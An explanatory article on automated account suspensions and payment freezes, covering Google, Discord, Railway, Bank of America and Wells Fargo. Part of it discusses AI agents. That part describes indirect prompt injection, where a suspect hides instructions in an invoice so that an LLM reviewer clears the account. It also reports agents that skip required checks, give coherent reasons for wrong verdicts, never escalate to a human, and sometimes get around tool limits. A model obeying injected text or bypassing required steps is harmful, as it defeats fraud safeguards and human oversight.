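# AI systems that suspend accounts, freeze payments and deny services

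## What counts as an irreversible action against an account?

Banks, online platforms and government agencies leave much of the blocking of customers to software that looks for signs of fraud, theft or rule-breaking. It can lock a person out, stop a payment or refuse a service before any employee has seen the case. An account is the record and login through which someone uses a service, such as a bank account, an email address or a shop on a marketplace. An adverse action is any decision that takes away or restricts a person's account, money or service. (US credit law gives the phrase a narrower meaning.) A company can often lift a mistaken adverse action in minutes, but by then the person may have lost money, files or their reputation. Whether the action was reversible therefore depends on whether the word covers only the decision or also the harm it caused.

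### The Google lockout of November 2026

Noah Dunnagan, a developer at the cloud company Railway, was trying out Antigravity, Google's app for writing software with AI. He had to pass an identity check before he could use its models. Google disabled his whole account before he had submitted the check, according to *虚偽説明？またGeminiでGoogleアカBAN報告、「想定外」として調査へ* (2026), a report on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. He posted a screenshot on X on November 28, and millions of people saw it.

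Google's stated grounds in its notice were that his account seemed to belong to a group of accounts that broke its policies, and that it "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", as Ammon News quoted in *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* that Google would consider the account for deletion from October 24, 2027 if he did not resolve the matter.

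Dunnagan lost Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity at once. According to Google's help page for locked-out users, *Your account is disabled*, the owner also can't use "Sign in with Google" to get into accounts at other companies. This affected Dunnagan less because the disabled account was his secondary one.

Two Google employees who work on its AI products answered Dunnagan on X within hours, and Google restored his account within a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that most people in his position have only the appeal form. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, blamed "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage" in a reply quoted in IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). The company's fuller statement described software that watches for hijacking or abuse, much as a bank watches for fraud,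 and that in rare cases flags an innocent account as a violator (a false positive). Google did not say how rare these cases are. Dunnagan guessed that leaving the account idle for a while and then activating a gift trial on it had looked like fraud.

The notice on Dunnagan's screen contained only the accusation of running a bot network. Google's later statement also mentioned the possibility that thieves had hijacked the account, which would make Dunnagan a victim rather than an offender.

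He suffered a suspension, a loss of access that the company can still reverse. A closure ends the account for good, and deletion of its data often follows. Google's word "disabled" covers both, since an unresolved suspension turns into a closure. A freeze is the financial counterpart of a suspension and stops money moving in or out of an account until the institution lifts it. A hold is milder and stops one payment or one feature for a short, fixed time during a check. An appeal is a request for the company, or an outside body, to review the decision.

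Google attributed the lockout to its account security systems. Dunnagan wanted to use Antigravity's AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to carry out actions as well as recommend them, but nothing in Google's explanation suggests that any AI agent caused the lockout.

Google announced two remedies. On December 1 it began letting more locked-out users regain access with a code sent by text message. It also rewrote Antigravity's terms so that a user who violates them loses access only to Antigravity, can appeal, and faces "no impact on your broader Google account", as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The new terms would not have helped Dunnagan, because his lockout came from the security systems, which can still disable everything at once. The text-message check does address lockouts like his, at least for people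 who can receive the code.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

In the narrowest sense, an action is irreversible when the company can no longer undo it, as with deleted data. Google says that a temporary lock deletes no emails, photos or files, but its help page allows for deletion if an account stays disabled. Google may also refuse to give the owner a copy of the data for some violations, including account hijacking, child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. An owner whom the software mistakes for a hijacker could therefore lose the chance to save anything. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), some users on X said that their files and emails were gone when they regained access. These anecdotes do not establish when or why the files disappeared.

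A lifetime ban on a person's identity also counts as irreversible if the company has no procedure for lifting it. An employee could technically change the entry, but in practice nobody will. Google comes close to this for certain violations. It reviews at most two appeals and closes any later ones, even if the person has found new evidence since the second refusal.

An action can also be easy to undo in the software and still leave permanent harm. On May 19, 2026, six months before Dunnagan's own trouble with Google, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account on which his employer, Railway, ran part of its business. Google Cloud rents out computing power, and Railway hosts other people's software. The suspension took down the applications and databases of Railway's 3 million users, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*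 (2026). Railway had done nothing to trigger it. Google had suspended several accounts in one automated action and gave the customers no advance notice.

Google lifted its suspension of Railway's account nine minutes after the trouble began (TechRadar, *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*), but the outage lasted about eight hours. A log of Google's actions alone would record only a nine-minute error. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains part of the reason. Railway also ran workloads outside Google Cloud, but parts of its network relied on Google Cloud. Once the stored traffic routes expired, customers could no longer reach those workloads either, although the workloads kept running the entire time (webhosting.today, 2026).

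For individuals, the lasting harm is more often a missed rent payment, lost customers, or an accusation. Google may report suspected child exploitation to the police or to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. If the suspicion is wrong, Google can fully restore the account, but it cannot undo the report.

Finally, many actions are fully reversible on the day the company takes them but become irreversible because nobody corrects them soon enough. According to the date in his notice, Dunnagan had almost eleven months before Google would consider deletion. That is generous for someone who reads the notice and can appeal, but much less so for someone in hospital or prison, or for the family of an owner who has died.

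Other deadlines are shorter and not set by the company, such as rent, which falls due whether or not an appeal is pending. Will Papper, whose Google account was locked on November 24 on suspicion of hijacking, wrote that recovery would have taken 30 days if he had not known someone at Google, according to すまほん!!'s *Google、アカウント停止問題は「誤検知」でAntigravity利用と無関係と説明。* (2026). The recovery process can also include waiting periods. One of Google's identity checks uses a short selfie video, and a person who fails it twice must wait 30 days to try again, according to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*.

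### How one lockout spreads

The size of the loss depends heavily on what else the account gives access to. A single login may open dozens of services, and other companies send password resets to the user's email address. Developers repeatedly pointed out in November that a user banned from Claude or Codex, the rival coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, loses a coding tool, while a user banned by Google can lose their email, their photos and the ability to recover other accounts.

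Freezing one service can also disrupt others, even when the user can still log in. Ed Andersen, another developer, wrote that Google froze his entire Payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone in a Family Mart shop. He said the freeze stopped AdSense, through which Google pays people for showing advertisements. That in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that shares advertising income with creators, cutting off part of his income. He never claimed to have lost his whole Google account, though Elon Musk and others reacted as if he had.

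Companies also act against groups of accounts. Google says it may disable "any affiliated accounts" of a person or organisation under sanctions, and in March 2023 it added a policy note about the role of automation in disabling multiple accounts created at once for abuse. It can also refuse features on one account because of a violation on another. Companies do this with good reason, since losing one account does little to stop a fraudster who has fifty. But the link between accounts is a guess and can be wrong. Dunnagan's notice linked him to "multiple other accounts". If software wrongly links a person to a group, the group's record counts against them.

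Shared lists can spread the harm from one company's decision to others. In Britain, banks and other firms check a fraud database run by the non-profit Cifas, where an entry can stay for six years. Mastercard's MATCH list records merchants whose card-processing contracts a bank has ended for cause. An entry lasts five years, and banks must check the list before they take on a new merchant. The firm that made a wrong entry can withdraw it, but by then other firms may have rejected the customer, and they have no particular reason to reconsider.

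### Four cases

These senses suggest a working definition. An action is irreversible if, by the time a correction is likely to arrive, everything the company can do to undo it would still leave the person with a serious loss. Four ordinary cases show how this works.

A declined card payment normally counts as reversible. The customer uses another card, or confirms the purchase and tries again, and suffers only a minute's embarrassment. It is irreversible only in unusual circumstances, such as when a traveller with one card and no cash needs a room that night. Andersen's declined payment for chicken was an ordinary, reversible case, but the account freeze that caused it was not.

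A week's freeze on wages is harder. The bank can release every penny, so by the bank's records nothing is missing. If the week falls just after the rent has gone out, and the person has food in the house, that may be nearly true. If it falls across the first of the month, the tenant may face a late fee, a mark against their credit and a landlord who has started to think about eviction. The bank can refund the fee. The rest is out of its hands. Two freezes of identical length can therefore land on opposite sides of the line, and the bank's software may have no idea which one it is imposing. (Banks have imposed much longer freezes than this.)

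A ban on a social media profile that someone has kept for fifteen years is reversible while the platform stores the data, because restoring the profile brings back the photographs and contacts. Deleting the data makes the ban permanent, and money could replace very little of what is lost. The date of deletion therefore matters more than the date of the ban. The stated reason also matters. When Meta bans someone for child exploitation and friends or an employer hear of it, restoring the profile does not repair the person's reputation.

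Wrongly closing a seller's account can do irreversible harm, even though the marketplace can reopen the account by changing its status in a database. While the account is closed, the seller still has to store stock and perhaps pay staff, buyers find other shops, and the seller's place in the search results slips. A small business with little money in reserve may fail within weeks, before its appeal succeeds, and reopening the account with every record intact would not undo that.

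On this definition, the name of an action doesn't reliably indicate how serious it is. A freeze can do permanent damage, while closing an idle account can do very little if the owner has a copy of the data. To judge how serious an action is, a company has to consider what the account is for and how long it takes to correct its own mistakes.

### Why companies automate these decisions

Companies lock accounts automatically partly because no workforce could read the activity on as many accounts as a company like Google has, with its billions of users. They also need to act fast, because a thief who gets into a bank account or a mailbox can empty it in minutes, and a lock the next morning is too late. Failing to act can be irreversible too, so an automatic lock is not always an overreach. A bank that lets a fraudulent transfer through often cannot get the money back, and the customer who loses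 it is as innocent as one whom the software wrongly locks out. The need for speed justifies stopping activity quickly, but it has little bearing on how soon to delete the data.

Legal duties also give firms a reason to restrict accounts. Banks must block dealings with people on sanctions lists and look for signs of money laundering, and US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. A firm may be fined or prosecuted for missing a real offender, but when it locks out an innocent customer, the customer usually suffers most of the harm.

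## How does an AI system come to suspend an account or freeze a payment?

An automatic lockout follows a sequence of steps that people at the company set in advance. Software collects signals about an account, turns them into a score or a match, compares the result with a threshold and takes an action. The customer then gets a message and may join a queue for appeal. Companies rarely describe their sequence in detail because fraudsters could use the information. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, had to explain part of its sequence in July 2026 after wrongly banning about 8,400 accounts.

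### One screenshot through the pipeline

Dellinger (2026) reported in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one of the banned users had uploaded a Minecraft screenshot. The user said Discord had permanently suspended the account for posting child sexual abuse material.

The signal here was a single image. Staff at each business decide which signals the software may use. A bank might collect the device, location, amount and recipient of a payment. Google's advertising arm uses account age, behaviour and patterns across campaigns, according to the company's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Complaints from other users can also be signals.

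Discord's software compared the screenshot with known harmful material and found it similar enough to count as a match. People choose the reference material and decide how similar an image must be to match it, and the software checks whether a particular image is that similar. At a bank, this step usually produces a score, and staff set the score above which the bank acts (the evidence threshold). Stripe, a payment processor, lets some of the platforms it serves adapt its risk checks to their own users, according to its *New features to help SaaS platforms manage risk and stay compliant*.

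Discord knew that similarity matching sometimes flags innocent images, so it chose a mild action. The software was supposed to "temporarily pause uploads" while a member of the Trust & Safety team looked at the image, according to the company's statement in Windows Central. Because of a bug, the software banned the account instead.

Companies typically write one message in advance for each type of violation, and the software picks which one to send. If the software makes a wrong match, the user is accused of something they didn't do.

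Accounts stayed banned even when a human reviewer cleared the image. Discord said the same bug had stopped the bans from lifting, while *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) describes a second bug. The problem began in May, and spreadsheets, chessboards and the grey-and-white checks that represent a transparent background reportedly triggered it too. Discord has since restored all the accounts.

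The software made only one judgement in this case, that two images looked alike, and Discord had allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. Most of the harm came from the faulty link between the review and the account.

### What the detectors look for, and how they fail

The simplest detector is a handwritten rule, such as one that holds any large transfer from an account opened that week. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, uses trained models for long-term defence and rules against attacks in progress. It said in April 2026 that its analysts could have a working rule within hours of spotting a fraud pattern. But a rule only catches what its author thought of. Rahil Sharma's *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses PaySim, a public simulation of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. PaySim contains 8,213 frauds, but its built-in rule flags just 16 transactions.

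A trained classifier learns patterns from past cases that people have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Sharma's classifier combines 300 small decision trees and gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1. Its average precision was initially 0.998, where 1 means that every fraud scores above every honest payment. It was this high because of a quirk of the simulator. In 99.45% of frauds, the sender's balance changed by almost exactly the amount of the payment, compared with 21.3% of honest transactions. When Sharma removed the data that revealed this difference, average precision fell to 0.768. A real bank's records also have quirks. If its investigators used to examine one kind of customer more closely, they will have found more fraud among those customers, and the classifier will learn to flag them more often.

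Classifiers also go out of date when honest people change their habits, a problem known as drift. In October 2026, banks reported finding customers' personal AI agents inside their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The banks struggled to tell agents from people, or to know whether the customer had agreed, as Shrivastav reported in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*. Rapid, regular clicking, which might once have been a good sign of a thief's software, could now come from a customer's assistant paying the gas bill. There is little research on this problem. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, found that only one of 18 sources on language models in fraud work focused on drift.

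Hijacked accounts are hard for any of these methods because the fraud is real but the score is attached to the account, not the thief. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the verification company ChainIT, describes how someone can reuse a merchant's accepted login to divert its payouts. Freezing those payouts protects the merchant, but closing the account for fraud punishes the merchant for being robbed. The software may not be able to tell a dishonest merchant from a robbed one using the transactions alone.

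Software that matches uploads against known illegal images doesn't have to judge what a picture shows. Typically, it reduces each known image and each upload to a short fingerprint and looks for close pairs. If it accepted only identical files, cropping a picture would be enough to evade it. But the looser the comparison, the more unrelated images will match. Grids may be especially prone to false matches, since a fingerprint that keeps only the coarse pattern of light and dark will be similar for many of them. The method also misses any illegal image that isn't on the list of known images.

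Some detectors use the links between accounts, such as payments or a shared device. Sharma tested this by planting 40 small fraud rings in PaySim. The ordinary classifier caught 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test data, and a version that also used links caught all 39. That version did slightly worse on the original frauds, catching 88.4% instead of 89.2%. The test was easier than real life because payments from the same rings could appear in both the training and test data.

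One useful clue was the number of different people who had paid into an account. That number is also high for a landlord, a church treasurer or someone collecting for a colleague's leaving present. This can lead to guilt by association, where someone is wrongly suspected because of real links to other people.

Reports from other people can reveal things that software can't observe, but they also let people turn the system against someone else. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers about buyers who fake photographs of mouldy food or cracked screens. If a buyer's messages contain certain keywords, the platform's software may intervene, and it often approves the refund. Under "refund-only" policies, the buyer keeps the goods and the merchant bears the loss. Interviewees described organised operations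 as well as individual cheats.

Coordinated false reports make one accusation look like many, and a platform that simply counts complaints will be misled. Lessard and colleagues similarly point out that two identity-check vendors repeating the same error do not provide two independent confirmations. The risk from false reports grows as platforms process complaints faster. Google says Gemini helped it act on more than four times as many user reports about ads in 2025 as in 2024.

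Language models are the newest kind of detector. The company writes its policy in ordinary prose, gives it to the model with the case file, and asks whether the account broke the rules. Staff can change the policy by editing a paragraph, without labelling thousands of new examples. The model can also consider context that a keyword rule would miss.

The case file may include text written by the suspect, who could hide an instruction in an invoice for the model to clear the account. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection. Gabani cites a public competition in which such attacks worked against all 13 leading models tested, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt. A fraudster who can keep trying could succeed at those rates. An accuser could use the same trick to get someone else banned. Gabani also cites an audit in which models rated the same sentences as more toxic and less professional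 in African American English than in Standard American English.

A threshold also depends on scores that match how often fraud actually occurs. If a model gives a hundred accounts a 90% chance of fraud, about ninety of them should turn out to be fraudulent. None of the 18 sources on fraud in Gabani's survey reported testing this.

### When an agent runs the steps

An AI agent can carry out most of this sequence itself. It reads the case, decides what other information it needs, calls a tool to fetch it, and repeats these steps until it is ready to give a verdict with written reasons. Another tool can freeze the account. Engineers therefore control much of what the agent can do by choosing which tools to give it, although agents sometimes find ways around such limits.

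When an AI agent handles a case, people no longer fully determine what evidence goes into the decision. According to Amazon, early versions of its sanctions-checking agents skipped the address check when two names looked different enough. Amazon then set a fixed order for the steps, so the agent that writes the recommendation can't start until the other agents have returned their results.

Sharma tested whether an agent's extra investigation improves decisions. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and examined 60 PaySim transactions that were hard for the classifier to classify, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the linked accounts, and similar past cases. It got 39 right, while treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud got 43 right.

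The two disagreed on eight cases, and the agent was wrong in six of them. That is weak evidence that the agent was worse, since eight tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. A newer model might well do better. More worrying, the agent gave coherent reasons even when it was wrong. In one case it called the classifier's score "the strongest piece of evidence", then cleared a fraudulent payment because the payment looked more like a past legitimate case than a past fraudulent one.

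In all eight disagreements, the agent cleared a payment that the classifier had flagged. Six of those decisions were wrong and would have let fraud through, while the other two were right and would have spared innocent customers. An agent with different instructions could easily make the opposite mistake and stop legitimate payments. This agent could have passed any case to a person but never did. Sharma concluded that an explicit rule should decide when to involve a human.

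### Four settings of authority

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on what happens after the agent decides. A company can let the agent recommend an action, act after a person approves, act unless a person vetoes it, or act alone.

Most of the agents that companies and researchers describe publicly only make recommendations. At Stripe, agents research narrow questions for compliance reviews, and a human reviewer must answer each question and make the decision. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) reports that the agents cut median handling time by 26% and that reviewers rated over 96% of their help as useful. It doesn't report whether the decisions became more accurate. The three investigation systems in Gabani's survey also prepare a case for someone to review.

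*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a smaller deployment that had run for one month and looks for money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. A language model explains each alert, and three analysts decide each case. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, which the paper attributes to broader coverage. The analysts said the explanations made their work easier. They also thought the system could be used to flag accounts before any suspicious payments were made, which would put some customers under suspicion for things they had not yet done.

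Under the approval setting, the agent prepares the freeze and a person has to confirm it. This protects the customer only if that person examines the evidence as well as the agent's summary, which may be persuasive but wrong. Coinbase may work this way. Blockworks reported that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, once admitted that account freezing had been a major problem "for longer than is acceptable". He has since said that AI cut the time to resolve account restrictions by about 90% and that humans still validate the outcomes, according to Stephanie, in *Brian Armstrong says Coinbase AI cut restriction delays by 90%*. "Validate" could mean approving each decision beforehand, which would fit the approval setting, or checking some decisions later, which would not.

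With a veto, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time. If the reviewers are too overloaded to look at a case, the agent freezes the account, whereas an agent that needs approval would do nothing. None of the companies discussed here describes using a veto.

Amazon comes closest to letting AI agents act alone. Its system checks about 2 billion transactions a day against sanctions lists, according to AWS's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening of billions* (2025). Simpler software finds possible matches and discards the weak ones. Agents then compare names and addresses, examine identity documents and reach a decision. They send a case to a person if the evidence is inconclusive or their confidence is too low.

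Amazon says its agents automate decisions for over 60% of its volume. It also says people are needed only in rare cases, but doesn't explain what happens to the remaining volume. It doesn't say how many automated decisions cleared a customer and how many blocked one. This is the most important figure for customers, because an agent that only dismisses false alarms can hardly hurt them. Amazon also reports 96% accuracy on historical decisions and says the agents outperform humans. If humans made those decisions, agreeing with them couldn't show that the agents are better, so Amazon must have used some other way to establish the right answers that it doesn't describe.

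Google's advertising business also seems to suspend many accounts without a person reading each case, although Google describes Gemini there more as a detector than as an agent. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, or about 68,000 a day. The total was 39.2 million in 2024, and Google attributes the drop to greater precision, according to PPC Land. Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* reports that the company cut incorrect suspensions by over 80%, but doesn't give the starting number or explain how the company identifies a mistake. If Google counts only successful appeals, the figure leaves out wrongly suspended advertisers who gave up.

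Meta is also moving to AI enforcement, but says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people still handle the most "high-stakes decisions". Ben Griefer, president of the payments company Maverick, distinguishes between an agent that flags a payment for review and one that declines a customer on its own. In *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?*, he argues that a person should sign off on the final ruling on a disputed high-value payment.

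The same system can take some actions on its own and need a person's approval for others. Discord meant its software to pause uploads automatically but to leave any ban to a person. A bug removed that approval step for about 8,400 accounts.

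## What happened when banks froze accounts automatically?

In 2020 and 2021, Bank of America used a simple automated filter to reject theft reports from more than 100,000 people on unemployment benefits, and froze many of their accounts. Two regulators investigated and cardholders sued, which made public much of how the filter worked.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, the bank had contracts with 12 US states to pay benefits onto prepaid cards. Each state decided who qualified, and the bank loaded the money and ran the accounts. Cardholders could report a withdrawal they hadn't made and ask for the money back. Until late September 2020, the bank's staff might then compare the location of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home and habits, look at footage from the bank's own cash machines, or contact the cardholder. These details come from the *Consent Order* (2022)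 against the bank from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company without a trial.

Reports of theft surged that summer. On September 28 the bank began running them through a filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank skipped the old steps, decided that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account. The cardholder could no longer spend the remaining balance, and the bank rejected new benefit payments, so someone who called about a few hundred stolen dollars could also lose the next week's income.

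The first indicator matched "PIN enabled transactions claiming a PIN compromise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Cash withdrawals require a PIN, so the filter flagged every report of a stolen ATM withdrawal, and the bank rejected them all. For these claims, the filter's precision (the share of flagged people who were dishonest) was therefore the same as the share of dishonest people among everyone who reported an ATM theft.

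Genuine victims had good reason to make this kind of report, because California's benefit cards initially had only a magnetic stripe, which thieves can copy more easily than a chip. The bank had been putting chips on its regular debit cards since 2014, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. The bank argues that its contract with California required only the magnetic-stripe standard.

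The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, staff acknowledged that identifying the fraudulent accounts would take a detailed review of each one, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports that the filter had wrongly rejected. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of rejected reports that really were false.

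The bank also ran the filter over reports going back to April 2020 and took back more than 11,000 refunds that it had told Californians were permanent. Some of the recipients had presumably spent the money. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

Between October 4 and December 2, 2020, a bug kept the bank from freezing flagged accounts. Two months of activity on those accounts might have helped the bank work out which cardholders were honest. Instead, it froze most of the accounts around December 17, except those of people who had asked it to reconsider or had already won their appeal.

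### Getting back in

In its standard letter, the bank told Californians that it suspected fraud or other suspicious activity involving their account or claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. A victim who had just reported fraud could easily have read this as agreement. The letter said the cardholder could ask for the claim to be reopened but did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze, several days after it began, and some cardholders never received one.

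Cardholders who called to find out more waited on hold for hours, and the bank's contractors wrongly told some of them that the state had ordered the freeze. People could report a theft only by phone, not at the bank's branches, and between September and December 2020 they waited over an hour on average to reach the team that could take the report.

Californians generally had to verify their identity again through the state's Employment Development Department to get an account unfrozen. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls each. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank met with the department dozens of times that summer but never mentioned that it was about to start freezing accounts and sending the account holders to the department.

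People could get around the department if their complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, because the bank made exceptions for them. Like Noah Dunnagan, whose post about his Google account went viral, they regained access partly because somebody important had noticed them.

Cardholders with frozen accounts went weeks or months without their benefits. The CFPB found that some paid late fees and interest, missed phone and utility bills, or faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

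On March 18, 2021, the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. A blocked card did not work either, but its holder could have the block lifted by proving their identity directly to the bank. The filter was no more accurate, but its mistakes did less damage because innocent cardholders could more easily regain access. But an identity check can't show who made a particular withdrawal, although it can expose someone who claimed benefits in another person's name. The bank also kept rejecting theft reports automatically until a federal court ordered it to stop in June 2021, so a cardholder could get the account back and still be missing the stolen money.

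### The rules the bank broke

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a US bank that receives a report of an unauthorised withdrawal must investigate in good faith and have a reasonable basis for rejecting the claim. It has ten business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed amount to the customer in the meantime. The longer limit rises to 90 days for certain transactions, such as debit card purchases in shops, but not for ATM withdrawals. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the withdrawal. Bank of America's filter in effect reversed this burden, because a claim that matched the filter was rejected unless the customer could get the bank to reconsider.

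These duties begin when a customer reports an error, so they do little to protect someone whose account a bank freezes on its own suspicion. The CFPB challenged the freezes under a broader ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In the CFPB's view, the freezes met all three conditions. Cardholders had lost access to their income, and the bank had sent them to an office that could not answer the phone. The CFPB called the reversed refunds "abusive", a separate category for practices that take unreasonable advantage of people who can't protect their own interests.

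In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to return the money it had wrongly refused and pay each person a lump sum for the harm done while they had no access. Anyone who had lost more could send evidence to an independent administrator. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB estimated that these payments would total hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

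The settlement also prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing a benefit card "solely" because of an automated filter, and required it to let Californians verify their identity at a branch. Both terms cover only benefit cards, not the bank's ordinary current accounts. The word "solely" leaves unclear how much an employee has to do before a decision stops being automatic.

### The bank's defence

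Bank of America was facing fraud on an enormous scale, which it has called "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". A declaration for the bank cited estimates from January 2021 of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims in California and over $32 billion in benefits stolen or illegally issued. The CFPB agreed that many criminals had obtained benefit cards and then falsely reported thefts to get more money. The bank argues that no fraud strategy catches only criminals, and that it had to balance stopping them against inconveniencing honest customers.

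This is a good reason to check theft reports carefully, and perhaps to delay some refunds, but a weaker one for rejecting every ATM claim. The billions cover fraud against the whole benefits system, much of it by people who should never have received a card, and don't show what share of theft reports were false. The bank also had its own money at stake. It had to refund genuine thefts, and a filter that rejected every ATM claim saved it from paying those as well as the false ones.

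The dispute is now heading for a jury. Cardholders first sued in January 2021. In June 2025 the court certified five classes, or groups of people who can sue together, over the rejected claims, reversed refunds, freezes, call centres and missing chips. The classes cover 109,000 Californians, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the law firms representing them.

Bank of America argues that it has since repaid everyone in full, so the court has no loss to triple under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If courts accepted this argument, a bank could reject every claim, keep the money for a year or two and then repay only the customers a regulator identified. The main deterrent would be fines, which a bank would face only if a regulator chose to act.

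The bank's other main argument is that the classes include criminals, whom nobody can reliably separate from honest cardholders. According to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*, it asked the court in June 2026 to break up several classes because of new evidence of benefits fraud. The difficulty is real, and some thieves may well share in any award. But it also counts against the filter, because three indicators could hardly have separated the two groups in 2020 if the bank still can't do so after years of litigation.

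On August 18, 2026, Judge Gonzalo Curiel allowed most of the case to proceed. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reported that claims for triple and punitive damages can go ahead. The judge found a genuine dispute about whether the bank had acted maliciously, partly because of evidence that it showed "conscious disregard" for cardholders' access to their benefits, as quoted in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an announcement by the other lead law firm for the cardholders. He also allowed a claim that the bank violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. That right normally binds governments, but the cardholders argue that the bank was acting for the state when it paid out benefits.

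A separate case in Nevada is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the claims by 123 named cardholders to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

### A million customers at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo froze far more accounts than Bank of America, even though its employees took part in the process. From at least 2011 until October 2016, its software looked for suspicious deposits and flagged the accounts "for employee review". A common fraud is to pay in a forged cheque and withdraw the money before the cheque bounces. When Wells Fargo suspected a fraudulent deposit, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank.

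Wells Fargo froze the accounts of more than a million customers. They couldn't use any of the money in those accounts for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

When the CFPB announced the settlement, it blamed "a faulty automated filter's determination". The order more carefully describes a belief based "largely" on the software. It does not explain what the employees checked or how often they disagreed with the software, but their involvement did not prevent mass freezes. Even a reviewer who correctly spotted a bad cheque would have done unnecessary harm by following the usual practice of freezing everything else.

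The CFPB objected mainly that Wells Fargo froze whole accounts when it could often have held only the suspicious deposit. The bank itself later adopted such holds. The CFPB's order required it to use them, or another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block every payment in and out of an account when the risk justified it.

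Wells Fargo agreed to pay over $160 million for the freezes, or roughly $160 per customer, with at least $150 for each affected customer or group of joint owners. That might cover a few late fees, but not the cost of an eviction. The payment was part of a $3.7 billion settlement that mostly concerned car loans, mortgages and other charges.

### What became of the orders

Wells Fargo (2025) announced on January 28, 2025 that the order against it had ended, but gave no reason. The order was due to expire by December 2025, or earlier if the bank completed the work it had promised, so the timing alone is not evidence that the regulator was lenient.

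Under President Trump, the CFPB has since scrapped nearly two dozen orders, according to NewsNation's *Trump’s CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees*. One of them concerned U.S. Bank, which the agency had accused of illegally freezing unemployment benefit cards. U.S. Bank had already paid a $15 million penalty and compensated customers when the CFPB (2025) ended the order in September 2025, so the change ended the agency's continuing supervision under the order.

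In December 2024, the CFPB sued JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo for allowing fraud to spread on Zelle, a payment network. It also dropped that case, in March 2025, according to the advocacy group Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo* (2025). Banks now face less pressure from the CFPB both to catch fraud and to avoid freezing innocent customers' accounts.

On June 18, 2026, the OCC ended its own order against Bank of America over the benefit cards (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's order was due to run until at least July 2027. The CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, listed no termination in June 2026, so the order's ban on freezing accounts based on a filter alone was probably still in force then.

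The laws behind these orders remain in force, and customers can sue under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act themselves. But private lawsuits are slow. The Californians had been waiting more than five and a half years when Judge Curiel sent their case towards trial. Each of them had also reported a theft, which triggered the bank's duty to investigate, an advantage that many customers with frozen accounts lack.

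### Payment firms and money mules

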